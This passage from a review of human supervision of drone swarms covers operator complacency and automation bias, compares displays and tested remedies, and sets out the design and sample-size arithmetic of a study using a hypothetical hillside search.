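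*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, which found better overall performance with a summary display, used a harder task. Each of four groups of 200 simulated drones had to choose the most valuable target nearby and move its base there. One display showed all 800 drones, coloured by whether they were exploring, favouring a target, or committed to one. The summary display showed one icon per group, with four quarters that brightened as more drones entered each state. Each target's icon had a green half that showed its value and a blue half that showed how many drones favoured it.

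The summary display makes it easier to see which way a group is leaning, because the operator doesn't have to count dots, while the other display makes it easier to see a drone that has strayed. Operators who used the summary display had an advantage on one central measure, the value of the chosen targets, but it was not statistically significant.

The two groups of 28 participants also came from different universities, one in Oregon and one in Tennessee, so the display was not the only difference between them. In a further analysis, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) combined the two displays with two decision-making models and found that no combination was best throughout.

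Earlier studies also had mixed results, according to the researchers. People did worse with summaries when sending a swarm to a place or keeping it away from one, but as well or better when recognising the structure of a group. None of these tasks required people to find a fault, so the results don't show which display is better for finding faults.

### Three faults on the hillside

How much an operator can see depends on the kind of fault as well as the display. In the search for the missing walker, one drone might stop, all the drones might use the same wrong map, or every drone might work properly while the group pursues the wrong goal.

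#### One drone stops

If the drones are travelling across the hillside together, a display of every drone shows 39 dots moving and one standing still. An operator who looks at the right part of the screen should see the stationary dot. If the drones have spread out and settled into fixed positions, the broken one looks like all the others.

How clearly a summary of the swarm shows a stopped drone depends on how the summary is calculated. If one of forty drones stops and the other 39 move on by 200 metres, the average position of all forty lags by only five metres. But Walker's centre mark is the midpoint between the swarm's outermost robots, so it could lag by about 100 metres, and the outer ellipse would stretch behind the flock. Once the stopped drone lost radio contact, it would drop out of the calculation, and the ellipse would shrink back around the other 39, making the swarm look healthy.

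An interface can mark faulty robots. The interface in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) shows active robots in dark blue, trapped ones in yellow and deactivated ones in light blue. This helps only if the software detects the fault. A drone that flies normally with a frozen camera would still appear dark blue. The experiments on asset degradation found that, without such markings, people are poor at detecting lost robots even when told to look for them.

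#### All the drones share a wrong map

Suppose the map loaded into every drone places the search area 200 metres too far east. The drones fly to the mapped sectors, spread out evenly and report the sectors as searched. If the area is a kilometre wide, its western fifth goes unsearched. If the operator's screen uses the same map, all forty drones appear in the right places, and their headings, spacing and coverage look correct, so neither a full display nor a summary reveals the error.

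Looking at the swarm more often would not help, because R is close to zero for anyone who looks only at the map. The operator needs independent evidence, as with a shared software fault. For example, a drone that the map places above the stream might send a picture of dry heather, or a colleague on the ground might mention that the drones are over the wrong slope.

#### Every drone works, but the goal is wrong

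A swarm can choose badly even when each member follows its rules correctly. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021) describes collectives that favour poorer targets because they are easier to evaluate than better ones. Distance is one possible reason. For example, drones might visit a possible sighting, return to base and recruit others in proportion to how promising it looked. Suppose a good sighting on a far ridge scores 90 and takes six minutes to visit, while a poor one near the base scores 70 and takes two. Per drone, the far sighting gains support at 90/6, or 15 a minute, and the near one at 70/2, or 35, so the poor sighting wins unless the rules correct for distance.

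A display of every drone would show a growing stream of drones heading for the near sighting. In the summary display from the experiment with four groups, the target's blue half would brighten while its green half stayed dim, so one icon would show that a poor target was gaining support. The operator would still have to look in time, because in that experiment a group committed to a target once 30% of its drones favoured it and began to move at 50%. If no drone had yet found the sighting on the ridge, neither display would show that a better choice existed.

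This fault might even increase trust, because the drones agree, move together and report no malfunction. People seem to base their trust on visible cues like these.

*Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* gives some evidence of how well people correct such choices. It compared an original decision rule with a corrected rule designed to reduce the bias. On difficult decisions, the corrected rule was 57% more accurate when the swarms worked alone. When a person supervised four swarms, teams with the corrected rule were 25% more accurate than teams with the original. The smaller gap suggests that operators fixed some of the original rule's bad choices but not all of them. They may have missed the rest, noticed them too late, or been busy with another swarm.

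## Which remedies have been tested?

Several remedies reduce complacency or automation bias when one person supervises a single automated system, though some reduce only one kind of error. No experiment appears to have shown that any of them helps a swarm operator catch more of the swarm's mistakes. Designers of remedies for swarms have mostly pursued other goals, such as lowering workload or helping the swarm survive bad commands, and some of their remedies are still proposals.

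### Training with failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures in training works better than a warning alone. Twenty-four engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the record of clicks showed what they had checked.

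The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their fault detection. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

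| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault evidently represent eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, so the difference is large but comes from few people. By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first fault. Failure training lets operators learn that lesson before a mistake can hurt anyone. But the students trained and were tested in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of work without a failure.

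The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, at about the same rate in both groups. Most of those who did had opened only some of the readings they needed to test the diagnosis. About a fifth had opened all the needed readings and followed the aid anyway.

In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. People then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while it reported no fault. Distrust didn't spread even between two functions of the same aid, although it had spread from one aid to another in the gauge experiments. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. For the hillside search, training would then include missed walkers and false sightings,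 and probably also faults that affect the whole swarm, such as a wrong map. No swarm experiment appears to have compared operators trained with and without such failures.

Explaining the problem to people had the opposite effect from letting them experience missed faults. In Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six false instructions, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better, and it still followed 43% of the false instructions. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

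For some participants, Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every instruction, but this made no difference to either kind of error. A prompt that appears with every message doesn't help people tell which one is wrong, so they may soon learn to ignore it.

### Returning a task to the operator

Operators who briefly take over an automated task have to look at information they may have stopped checking. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this remedy in 1996. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Both groups then detected significantly more automation failures than people whose engine task stayed automated throughout.

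The ten minutes of manual work may have revived the habit of looking at the engine display, or given people practice in recognising a malfunction. The benefit lasted into the final session, but the experiment was too short to show how often an operator on a long shift would need to take over.

The interface could hide the software's labels for ten minutes so that the operator classifies the pictures alone, without also having to fly forty drones by hand. Nobody appears to have tested this. Nam and colleagues studied a swarm whose control passed between a person and an algorithm, but they measured trust and targets found, not whether people caught more failures after a period of manual control.

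### Accountability and a second person

People who must justify their decisions have a reason to check more carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites this as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most accountability research concerns dealings between people.

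The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator, but performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and the reason may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots already answer for their flying every day, so being held accountable in an experiment may add little.

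What the operator is accountable for also matters. An operator accountable only for missed walkers has a reason to accept every report, while one accountable only for wasted trips has a reason to reject doubtful ones. Either rule could change the operator's signal-detection criterion without improving d′. No swarm experiment seems to have tested accountability directly. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw's simulated air battle, in which people with more money at stake intervened more often but did not score significantly higher.

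A second person should help if the two people check independently. Participants in Skitka's crew experiment missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only

0.31 × 0.31 = 0.10

or 10% of the time. The crews got nothing like this benefit over people who worked alone.

The co-pilots had other work to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed an event had to alert the pilot within ten seconds. Co-pilots may also have tried less hard because someone else was watching. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as they did alone. A parallel study of professional crews at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison,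 so it couldn't show whether the second pilot helped.

Two swarm operators who look at the same map and software labels are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If one of them judged the pictures before seeing the labels, their checks would be more independent, but that person would need more time. Gao and colleagues' rescue-robot operators worked in pairs, but again the study had no comparison group of operators working alone.

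### Agents that adjust the operator's workload

Some researchers want software to decide how much of a swarm's work the operator should do at any moment. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022) proposes a framework for such an agent, called MICAH. The agent would monitor five things:

- progress on the mission;
- the state of the swarm, such as whether it is breaking apart;
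- how well the operator and the swarm are working together;
- the operator's mental state, including workload, fatigue and attention;
- the complexity of the task.

If sensors showed that the operator was overloaded, the agent could give part of the swarm more autonomy so the operator could concentrate on the most critical task. If the operator's attention lapsed, the agent could reduce the swarm's autonomy to regain it. The framework needs several indicators because no single one identifies the problem. For example, a low rate of rescues might be due to the swarm, the operator or poor communication between them.

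MICAH draws on adaptive systems that the researchers had built before, but it is a proposal based on a literature review, not a tested remedy for complacency. There is better evidence for software that helps coordinate the robots' tasks, whatever the operator's mental state. Parnell, Fischer and colleagues report in *Trustworthy UAV relationships* that Ramchurn and others found people had a lower workload and re-planned better when an algorithm helped allocate tasks than when they allocated them all by hand. That result does not establish that the operators noticed more of the algorithm's mistakes.

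A lower workload can even hide a problem. Suppose the hillside operator spends 40 seconds of each minute checking reports. An agent detects the strain and lets the drones dismiss half the reports themselves, which cuts the checking to 20 seconds. The operator gains time to study the remaining reports, but if one of the dismissed reports shows the walker, the operator never sees it. The agent's measure of workload improves by the same amount whether or not that happens.

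It would be more useful to adjust autonomy according to how well the operator catches failures, as the 1996 experiment did for one group. But the experimenters had created every failure, so they could tell which ones the operator missed. On a real mission, software that could detect missed failures could report them to the operator. To measure the operator's performance, the agent would have to insert test cases, such as an old picture of a boulder labelled as a person, and remove them before anyone sent a rescue team.

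### Limiting the damage from bad commands

Shared control aims to make the swarm less vulnerable to an operator who doesn't check its behavior. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, point out that a swarm can survive the loss of individual robots, but an operator with complete authority over it becomes a single point of failure. They propose that the swarm treat the operator's input as information to weigh alongside what the robots find.

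Crandall and colleagues' design uses a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees. Robots leave a hub to explore possible sites, return to recruit others, and commit to a site when enough of them support it. The operator can place virtual beacons that attract or repel robots. Each beacon expires, robots sometimes ignore it, and the operator has to wait before placing another, so a distracted operator can't leave the robots stuck in one place. The researchers expected greater operator influence to reduce fault tolerance, but they had not yet measured how much or tested the design with users.

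In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall later tested a version with 100 simulated robots. Their moderating software let only one to five robots leave the hub towards a beacon until others had returned from that direction, so the operator could not keep sending robots into a trap from which none came back.

The researchers first tried the moderating software on simulated operators. One always sent robots to the site the display had originally labelled best, whatever the robots reported, which amounts to extreme automation bias. When the labels were wrong, the swarm chose the best site in 11 of 30 runs with the software and almost never without it.

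Thirty-six people each completed three runs. One group could have eight beacons active at once, a second could have only one, and a third had one beacon and the moderating software. The display was accurate in one run, omitted the best site in another, and gave the wrong quality for most or all of the sites in the third.

| Runs in which the swarm chose the best site, out of 12 | Accurate display | Best site missing | Wrong labels |
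|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon with moderating software | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The software that had helped simulated operators did not help real ones. Overall, the swarm chose the best site in 50% of runs with the software, compared with 61% with one unmoderated beacon and 69% with eight such beacons. The differences between the three groups were not significant, but the effect of the operator's influence depended significantly on the quality of the information.

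When the labels were wrong, people with eight beacons almost always found the best site, so they can't have followed the display blindly. Ashcraft and colleagues report that people with more beacons were more likely to explore and to confirm what the display showed. Providing more beacons is the closest the study comes to a remedy for automation bias, because it made checking easier. But they did not measure complacency, and 12 runs per condition is a small sample. The difference between eight beacons and the moderating software when labels were wrong was significant, but it was one of 36 comparisons, some of which would probably reach significance by chance.

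The extra influence also meant that more swarms failed to agree on any site within the time limit. This happened in seven of 36 runs with eight beacons, compared with one of 36 with one unmoderated beacon. People with eight beacons placed about 20 a minute, compared with five a minute for those with one. Four of the seven failures occurred when the display was accurate and people had the least need to explore. Constant input can keep pulling robots away before enough of them support one site, which is an extreme case of the harm that neglect benevolence describes. Too little influence can also prevent agreement, because the operator can't break a tie between two similar sites.

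In these runs, people could check a site only by sending robots there, so each check disturbed the swarm. Opening a picture from a drone doesn't disturb anything. A remedy that encourages people to check more is therefore safer for a swarm if they can look without giving a command.

### What operators say they would need

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) propose an architecture for human-swarm teams based on transparency, which they define as covering interpretability, explainability and predictability. They argue that transparency supports situation awareness, which in turn supports effective, trustworthy teamwork. With this design, the drones on the hillside might send messages in terms the operator understands, give reasons for each report, and forecast where they will go next. The architecture is a proposal, and experiments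 on particular displays have shown that more explanation doesn't always help people reject mistakes.

Parnell and colleagues asked six drone operators about trust in the drones they flew and in swarms. For a swarm, the operators said they would want:

- experience of how it behaves in unusual situations, probably gained in simulations;
- a quick way to find out what has gone wrong, and what the other drones will do about it;
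- standard responses they can recognise, so that they know, for example, that the drones are landing because a crewed aircraft is approaching;
- a system that largely manages itself and doesn't give them too much information.

None of the six interviewees had operated a swarm, so their answers are informed guesses. All were men recruited through the researchers' project contacts, with between six and 400 hours of logged flying time. Their answers suggest requirements for designers to test, but six people are too few to show how common those requirements are. The interviews were also about what would make operators trust a swarm, which may differ from what would help them catch its mistakes.

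Some answers suggest how complacency could develop. One operator, describing a single aircraft, said, "I don't even look at the plane because I know that it's solid." He mentioned its health monitoring, so not watching the plane may be a sensible use of his attention, but only if the monitoring works. Another operator said he didn't care whether a swarm was doing what it was supposed to, but would want to know when something failed.

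An alert would meet that request only for faults that the software detects. Alberdi et al. (2009), whose work began with a case study of computer-assisted cancer detection, describe how people who use alerting tools come to make omission errors. Students with an aid often made such errors in the 1999 flight simulation. A swarm interface could show when each drone last passed an independent test, so that the operator needn't treat the absence of an alert as proof that the drone is working. This idea would also need to be tested with operators.

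## What would a rigorous study require?

Published reviews of human-swarm research contain little on whether operators check the swarm enough. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) searched three databases for human factors work on drone swarms, found 143 articles and kept 55. They sorted these into five themes: interaction strategies, interface design, management, operator monitoring and trust. The operator monitoring theme covers five papers that took physiological measurements of the operator, not studies of how operators monitor a swarm. They mention complacency only in passing, alongside boredom and fatigue. They also found very little guidance for designers.

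The search terms may explain part of the gap. An article had to use a phrase such as "human swarm interaction" and a word for drones, so the search could easily miss experiments on small teams of drones. Those by Hartzler and colleagues and by Walliser and colleagues did record what people checked.

Barca's 2026 review calls for more work on remote interaction, poor communications, swarm autonomy, real-world tests and trust. It mentions complacency in one sentence, as a possible result of giving a swarm the wrong level of autonomy. Barca mostly discusses trust as something to increase, because people can use swarms only if they trust them. A complacent operator, however, may trust a swarm too much. He also recommends that swarms show when they are uncertain, which could help operators decide what to check.

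Two narrower papers also report research gaps. *Opportunities and Challenges in Human Swarm Interaction* reviewed nine papers on drone swarms, which all covered gesture control and used a median of three drones per study. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) reports that researchers lack systematic ways to study swarm operators' situation awareness.

Most recent experiments were not designed to test whether people notice a failure they don't expect. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), for example, recorded the heart rate and skin conductance of 18 volunteers as they worked with a swarm, then had them rate their workload and the system's usability. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025) used questionnaires and eye tracking in 20 trials with an automated cloakroom, and found that trust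 depended more on the swarm's performance and reliability than on how it moved.

### One search, three arrangements

To find out whether swarms make people more complacent, researchers could have participants supervise the same hillside search in one of three arrangements. Some would supervise a single fast drone. Others would supervise a multi-robot team of 24 drones, each with its own sector and reports. The rest would supervise a swarm of 24 drones that spread out by local rules and take commands as a group. Because the team and the swarm have the same number of drones, that number couldn't explain a difference in complacency between those two groups.

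The study should give participants in every arrangement the same number of reports and failures per hour, rather than give every drone the same reliability. If every drone failed once in 24 hours on average, a person with one drone would see one failure a day and a person with 24 would see one an hour, so people with the team or the swarm would get far more practice with failures. The researchers could show everyone the same pictures and software labels in the same order, and change only which drone appears to have sent them.

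The failure also has to be possible in all three arrangements, as a gap in coverage would be. A single drone can skip a strip of ground between two passes, a team member can turn back before the edge of its sector, and members of a swarm can drift too far apart. In each case the software would mark the area as searched, but a coverage map, which the participant can open at any time, would show the strip that no camera had passed over. False sightings, such as a boulder labelled as a person, would test for commission errors.

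The gaps should have the same area and the same chance of hiding the walker, so that missing any one of them is equally serious. Participants should also lose the same amount of money for each gap they miss, and a smaller amount for each check. The researchers can then use those amounts to calculate how often an ideal operator would check.

Finally, the faults should be equally easy to see in each arrangement. The researchers could have pilot participants do nothing but look for gaps, and adjust the map's shading in each arrangement until they spot, say, 90% of them. Widening the swarm's gaps would also make them easier to see, but it would leave more ground unsearched and so change the consequences of missing one.

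Hunt and colleagues' test with the vanishing drone suggests a way to score the pilot. Their participants chose among four colours, so a person who had seen nothing could still be right about a quarter of the time. If pilot participants had to say which quarter of the hillside contained the gap, and 70% of their answers were right, the share they had actually recognised would be about

(0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60

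A swarm's faults may naturally be harder to see, and matching the faults in this way removes that difference, which may matter in practice. A matched study can show whether people check a swarm less carefully, but an employer also wants to know how many failures operators would miss. An extra swarm group with unadjusted faults would help answer that.

### What each comparison would isolate

In each arrangement, half the participants would only supervise the search, while the other half would also answer radio calls and plan the rescue team's route. The invented results below show the pattern to look for.

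| Share of people who detect the first gap | Search only | Search and other tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Team of 24 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Swarm of 24 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

Comparing one drone with the team isolates the effect of supervising more machines when the amount of information stays the same. Comparing the team with the swarm isolates the effect of letting the drones coordinate themselves and take commands as a group. The drop from the "search only" column shows how much detection suffers when other work divides the participant's attention.

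If people with the swarm detected fewer gaps in both columns, the reason might simply be that the researchers failed to match the faults. An interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, would be much better evidence that swarms differ. Here, it would mean that competing tasks reduce detection more with a swarm than with a team. In the table, the two reductions differ by 20 points.

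The record of checks would help explain such an interaction. If busy people with the swarm opened the coverage map less often than busy people with the team, they probably gave the swarm less attention. If they opened it just as often, they may have found the swarm harder to take in at a glance. Failures are equally frequent and serious in both arrangements, so an ideal operator would check equally often in each if checks took equally long.

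Comparing constant with varying reliability would require a separate session, because participants who have not yet seen a drone fail cannot know whether the failure rate is steady. The first session would run for about 90 minutes without a fault before the first gap appears. False sightings would come later, so that the gap is the first fault participants see.

In a second session on another day, the same people would face repeated failures. Half would have a steady failure rate and half a varying one with the same average, to test whether the 1993 result holds for swarms. Three arrangements, two workload levels and two reliability patterns would make 12 groups. If it mattered more with the swarm than with the team whether the rate was steady or varying, swarms would differ in that way too.

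### Recording what people check

The computer would log each time a participant opens a picture or the coverage map, how long it stays open, and what the participant does next. An eye tracker would record when participants look at information that is always on the screen. Researchers could use these records to calculate the time between checks, the share of coverage gaps that participants detect, and the share of sightings that they verify before accepting.

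Each gap should stay visible for longer than the ideal interval between checks, so that anyone who checks often enough can't miss it through unlucky timing. If the ideal interval is ten minutes, for example, a gap could last 15. The researchers also need to count false reports of gaps, because someone who reports a gap every ten minutes will catch all the real ones.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, show how much records of clicks can add to a study. Their 88 engineering students used the same kind of spacecraft simulation as Bahner and colleagues' participants, and it recorded their clicks in the same way. The automated aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

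Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Only one knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Since clicks and gaze can't show what a person took in, the swarm study should borrow Reichenbach and colleagues' procedure. Their program stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and the researchers immediately asked what the student had seen. The first swarm session would likewise end when the participant reported the gap or the 15 minutes ran out. Everyone would also learn from the questions that the drones can fail, so people who missed the first gap would not start the second session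 with a false idea of the drones' record.

#### Why trust ratings are only a supplement

In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, an early failure sharply lowered trust, which recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. But the students who had seen that failure continued to check more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. A researcher who had only the final trust ratings might have concluded that the early failure no longer mattered.

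Other evidence suggests that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. A mean trust rating could therefore exaggerate how much a more reliable swarm changes what its operators do.

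Trust ratings are still worth collecting, since they may help explain why people check less. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) ask participants every ten minutes how much they trust each robot and the team as a whole. Separate ratings for the parts and the whole would also suit a swarm study. But asking every ten minutes may remind people that the robots can fail, so it would be safer to ask before and after the first session.

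*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering its components. Replacing "the system" with "the swarm" may be harmless, but a study would need to test this.

#### Why response delay is ambiguous

Ficke and colleagues treat a fast response to a robot's message as a sign of low trust, because an alert person responds quickly to possible problems. But in Hussein and colleagues' experiments, higher trust went with faster responses. Both could be right, since a person can answer quickly either because they are watching closely or because they accept the message without looking. In the degradation experiment with 23 people, response delay barely correlated with trust.

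Reichenbach and colleagues measured how long students took to decide after an alarm and which readings they opened. An early failure affected how much the students checked but had no significant effect on how long they took. Response time can still help if the study also logs what participants did during that time.

### How many people would it take?

Each participant can contribute only one first failure, so the study needs many participants. Suppose 70% of people detect the first gap when they have no other tasks and 50% do when they have some. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each group must be

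[1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.6 is the average of the two detection rates. The total is 186 people.

Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many people as the original comparison, or 4 × 186 = 744, which rounds to 750. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half the participants. Halving the number of people doubles the variance (the square of the uncertainty) of each difference. Subtracting one difference from the other adds their variances, so the result has four times the variance of the original comparison.

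That calculation assumes detection rates near the middle of the scale, where results vary most. With the rates in the table, about 126 people per group would be enough, or 504 for the team and swarm conditions. Adding the single-drone condition brings the total to 756, so 750 is a reasonable target for the whole first session.

A smaller interaction would take many more participants to detect. If competing tasks reduced detection by 20 points with the team and 30 with the swarm, the interaction would be ten points. At middling detection rates, a study of 750 people in four groups would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding it, and an 80% chance would require about 3,000 people. A nonsignificant result would therefore not show that swarms and teams are alike. The researchers should report the range of interactions that their data can't rule out.

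#### What repeated failures can and can't save

The second session can get more information from each person. If everyone faces m failures, the number of people required shrinks by roughly the factor

(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

where ρ measures how similar one person's results are from failure to failure. With ten failures and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 0.37, and the 93 people per group become 35.

But the later failures are no longer rare or surprising. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail (about 20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). If the rate stayed at 4.5% after the first failure, the average over ten failures would be about 6%. An employer who relied on that average would badly underestimate the risk of an operator's first mistake after months without trouble.

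Both sessions are needed because the first estimates how people respond to a rare failure, while the second tests whether a steady failure rate makes them less watchful. The second session could detect an interaction of about 15 points between the team and the swarm, given 126 people in each combination of arrangement and reliability pattern, the same ten failures and a ρ of 0.3.

### A manipulation that fell short

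A study of this size would waste a lot of money if its conditions differed less than the researchers intended. An experiment with professional drone operators illustrates the danger. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to raise or lower operators' trust in the US Army's drone simulator, so that they could later study other influences, such as fatigue.

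Twenty-two operators of Gray Eagle and Shadow drones each flew a 60-minute mission. They searched for an important target in an area full of civilians while also confirming or denying software alerts about possible armoured vehicles. The software was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. The researchers expected this to have a very large effect on trust (d = 1.0, a difference of one standard deviation between the groups) because earlier experiments had found effects of about that size.

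Neither of the two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups, and Wilson and colleagues estimated the effect size at less than 0.2. Operators with the more accurate software did rate it as more consistent and said they would believe it more when uncertain. But these findings come from two individual questions, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

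The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the manipulation. Wilson and colleagues planned for 34 participants but recruited 22 because of the pandemic. That gave them only about a 60% chance of detecting even the effect they expected. If the observed effect was about 0.1, which fits their published statistics, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to just under 1. Trust could therefore have differed considerably between the groups, though probably by less than the researchers had hoped.

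The design may also have made reliability less important to the operators, because they were told to verify every alert and the software was secondary to the search for the main target. The number of alerts matters too, because a small number gives operators little basis for different levels of trust. Ten alerts in an hour, for example, would include about one false alarm at 90% accuracy and three at 70%. Wilson and colleagues recorded the operators' actions on video but report only questionnaire answers, so readers can't tell whether operators used the better software differently.

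A pilot for the swarm study should therefore test each manipulation before the main experiment begins:

- People in the second session should be able to tell, when asked afterwards, whether the failure rate was steady.
- The radio calls and route planning should noticeably reduce the time people spend looking at the search.
- People who only watch for gaps should spot them equally often in all three arrangements.
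- Participants should not have guessed that the first session was leading up to a failure.

Researchers should calculate the main study's sample size from the smallest effect that would matter to someone who runs a rescue service, rather than from the effect found in the pilot. An estimate from 11 people per group is uncertain by more than 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, so a pilot that overestimates the effect could lead them to recruit far too few people.

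### Deciding on the analysis beforehand

The researchers should preregister the study and name the comparison between the team and the swarm under competing tasks as the main test. With 12 groups, there are so many possible comparisons that some would probably be significant by chance.

Researchers should also specify whom they will exclude. They should count a participant who falls asleep during the first session as having missed the gap, rather than exclude that person, as the convoy study did.

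For the second session, a suitable analysis is a mixed-effects logistic model. In its simplest form it is

ln(odds of detecting a failure) = effects of the conditions + person + fault

The odds are the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss. The "person" term accounts for some people being better at detecting failures than others, and the "fault" term accounts for some gaps being harder to see. Without the "person" term, the analysis would count ten results from one participant as if they came from ten people, which is also the problem with Nam and colleagues' tests.

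Each participant faces only one gap in the first session, so the statistical model does not need a "person" term. The gap should vary between participants, because otherwise the result might depend on one easily noticed strip of ground. The researchers could prepare a dozen gaps and distribute them evenly across the groups.

The plan also has to specify the scale for measuring the interaction. Suppose competing tasks reduced detection from 90% to 80% with the team and from 70% to 50% with the swarm. The fall is twice as large with the swarm in percentage points, but about the same in odds. The odds drop from 9 to 4 with the team and from 2.33 to 1 with the swarm, a factor of roughly 2.3 in both cases. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could report either conclusion.

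Percentage points are the better choice for the main test because they correspond directly to the number of failures that operators miss. A test in percentage points would also need only about 500 people in the team and swarm groups to detect the interaction in the table of invented results, while a test of the odds would need more than 1,300.

### Trained operators and long sessions

Participants should resemble swarm operators, and the experimental task should resemble their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* includes two studies that found automation bias in experts, such as medical students, whose experimental task did not match their usual one. Replacing unmotivated volunteers with drone pilots would therefore not be enough if the pilots were given an unfamiliar puzzle.

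Few countries have 750 people who supervise drone swarms for a living, so most participants would have to be newly trained. Reichenbach and colleagues gave their students about four hours of practice on the first day and a 45-minute test on the second, and admitted only those who passed. Each participant received €70 for the whole experiment. At that rate, payments to 750 people alone would total €52,500.

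A qualifying test must also be hard to pass by luck. Hunt and colleagues' online participants had to identify the vanished drone's colour in at least three of seven practice clips and give varied workload ratings. Someone who guessed among four equally likely colours would get three or more right about 24% of the time. Requiring at least five correct answers would reduce this to about 1%.

Professional operators could take part in a smaller parallel study. If 60 of them supervised the swarm while handling competing tasks and 60% detected the first gap, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±12 percentage points. This estimate would be too imprecise to test an interaction, but it would show whether professionals perform very differently from newly trained people.

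Ninety minutes without a failure may be too short for complacency to develop fully. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, among students who had not seen an earlier failure, six of the 22 who had received five correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with three of the 22 who had received 20. The researchers had expected a longer run of correct advice to make people less careful, but the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant. Groups of 22 are too small to establish either pattern, so the swarm study should vary the length of the fault-free period, at least for the professionals, who could supervise the search over several full shifts.

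People may become more alert near the end of a session. Reichenbach and colleagues told all their students to expect five half-hour blocks but ended some sessions after one, so the students could not anticipate the critical failure. The swarm study could use the same deception if an ethics board approved it and the researchers explained it afterwards.

Long shifts also cause fatigue, which may not simply make people rely more on automation. Most of Wilson and colleagues' operators arrived at about six in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The most tired gave the accurate software especially high trust ratings and the inaccurate software especially low ones. This could easily be a chance result, because the study divided 22 people among two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue. The swarm study should record fatigue and randomly assign people to conditions within each time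 of day.

### A shared simulator and a real hillside

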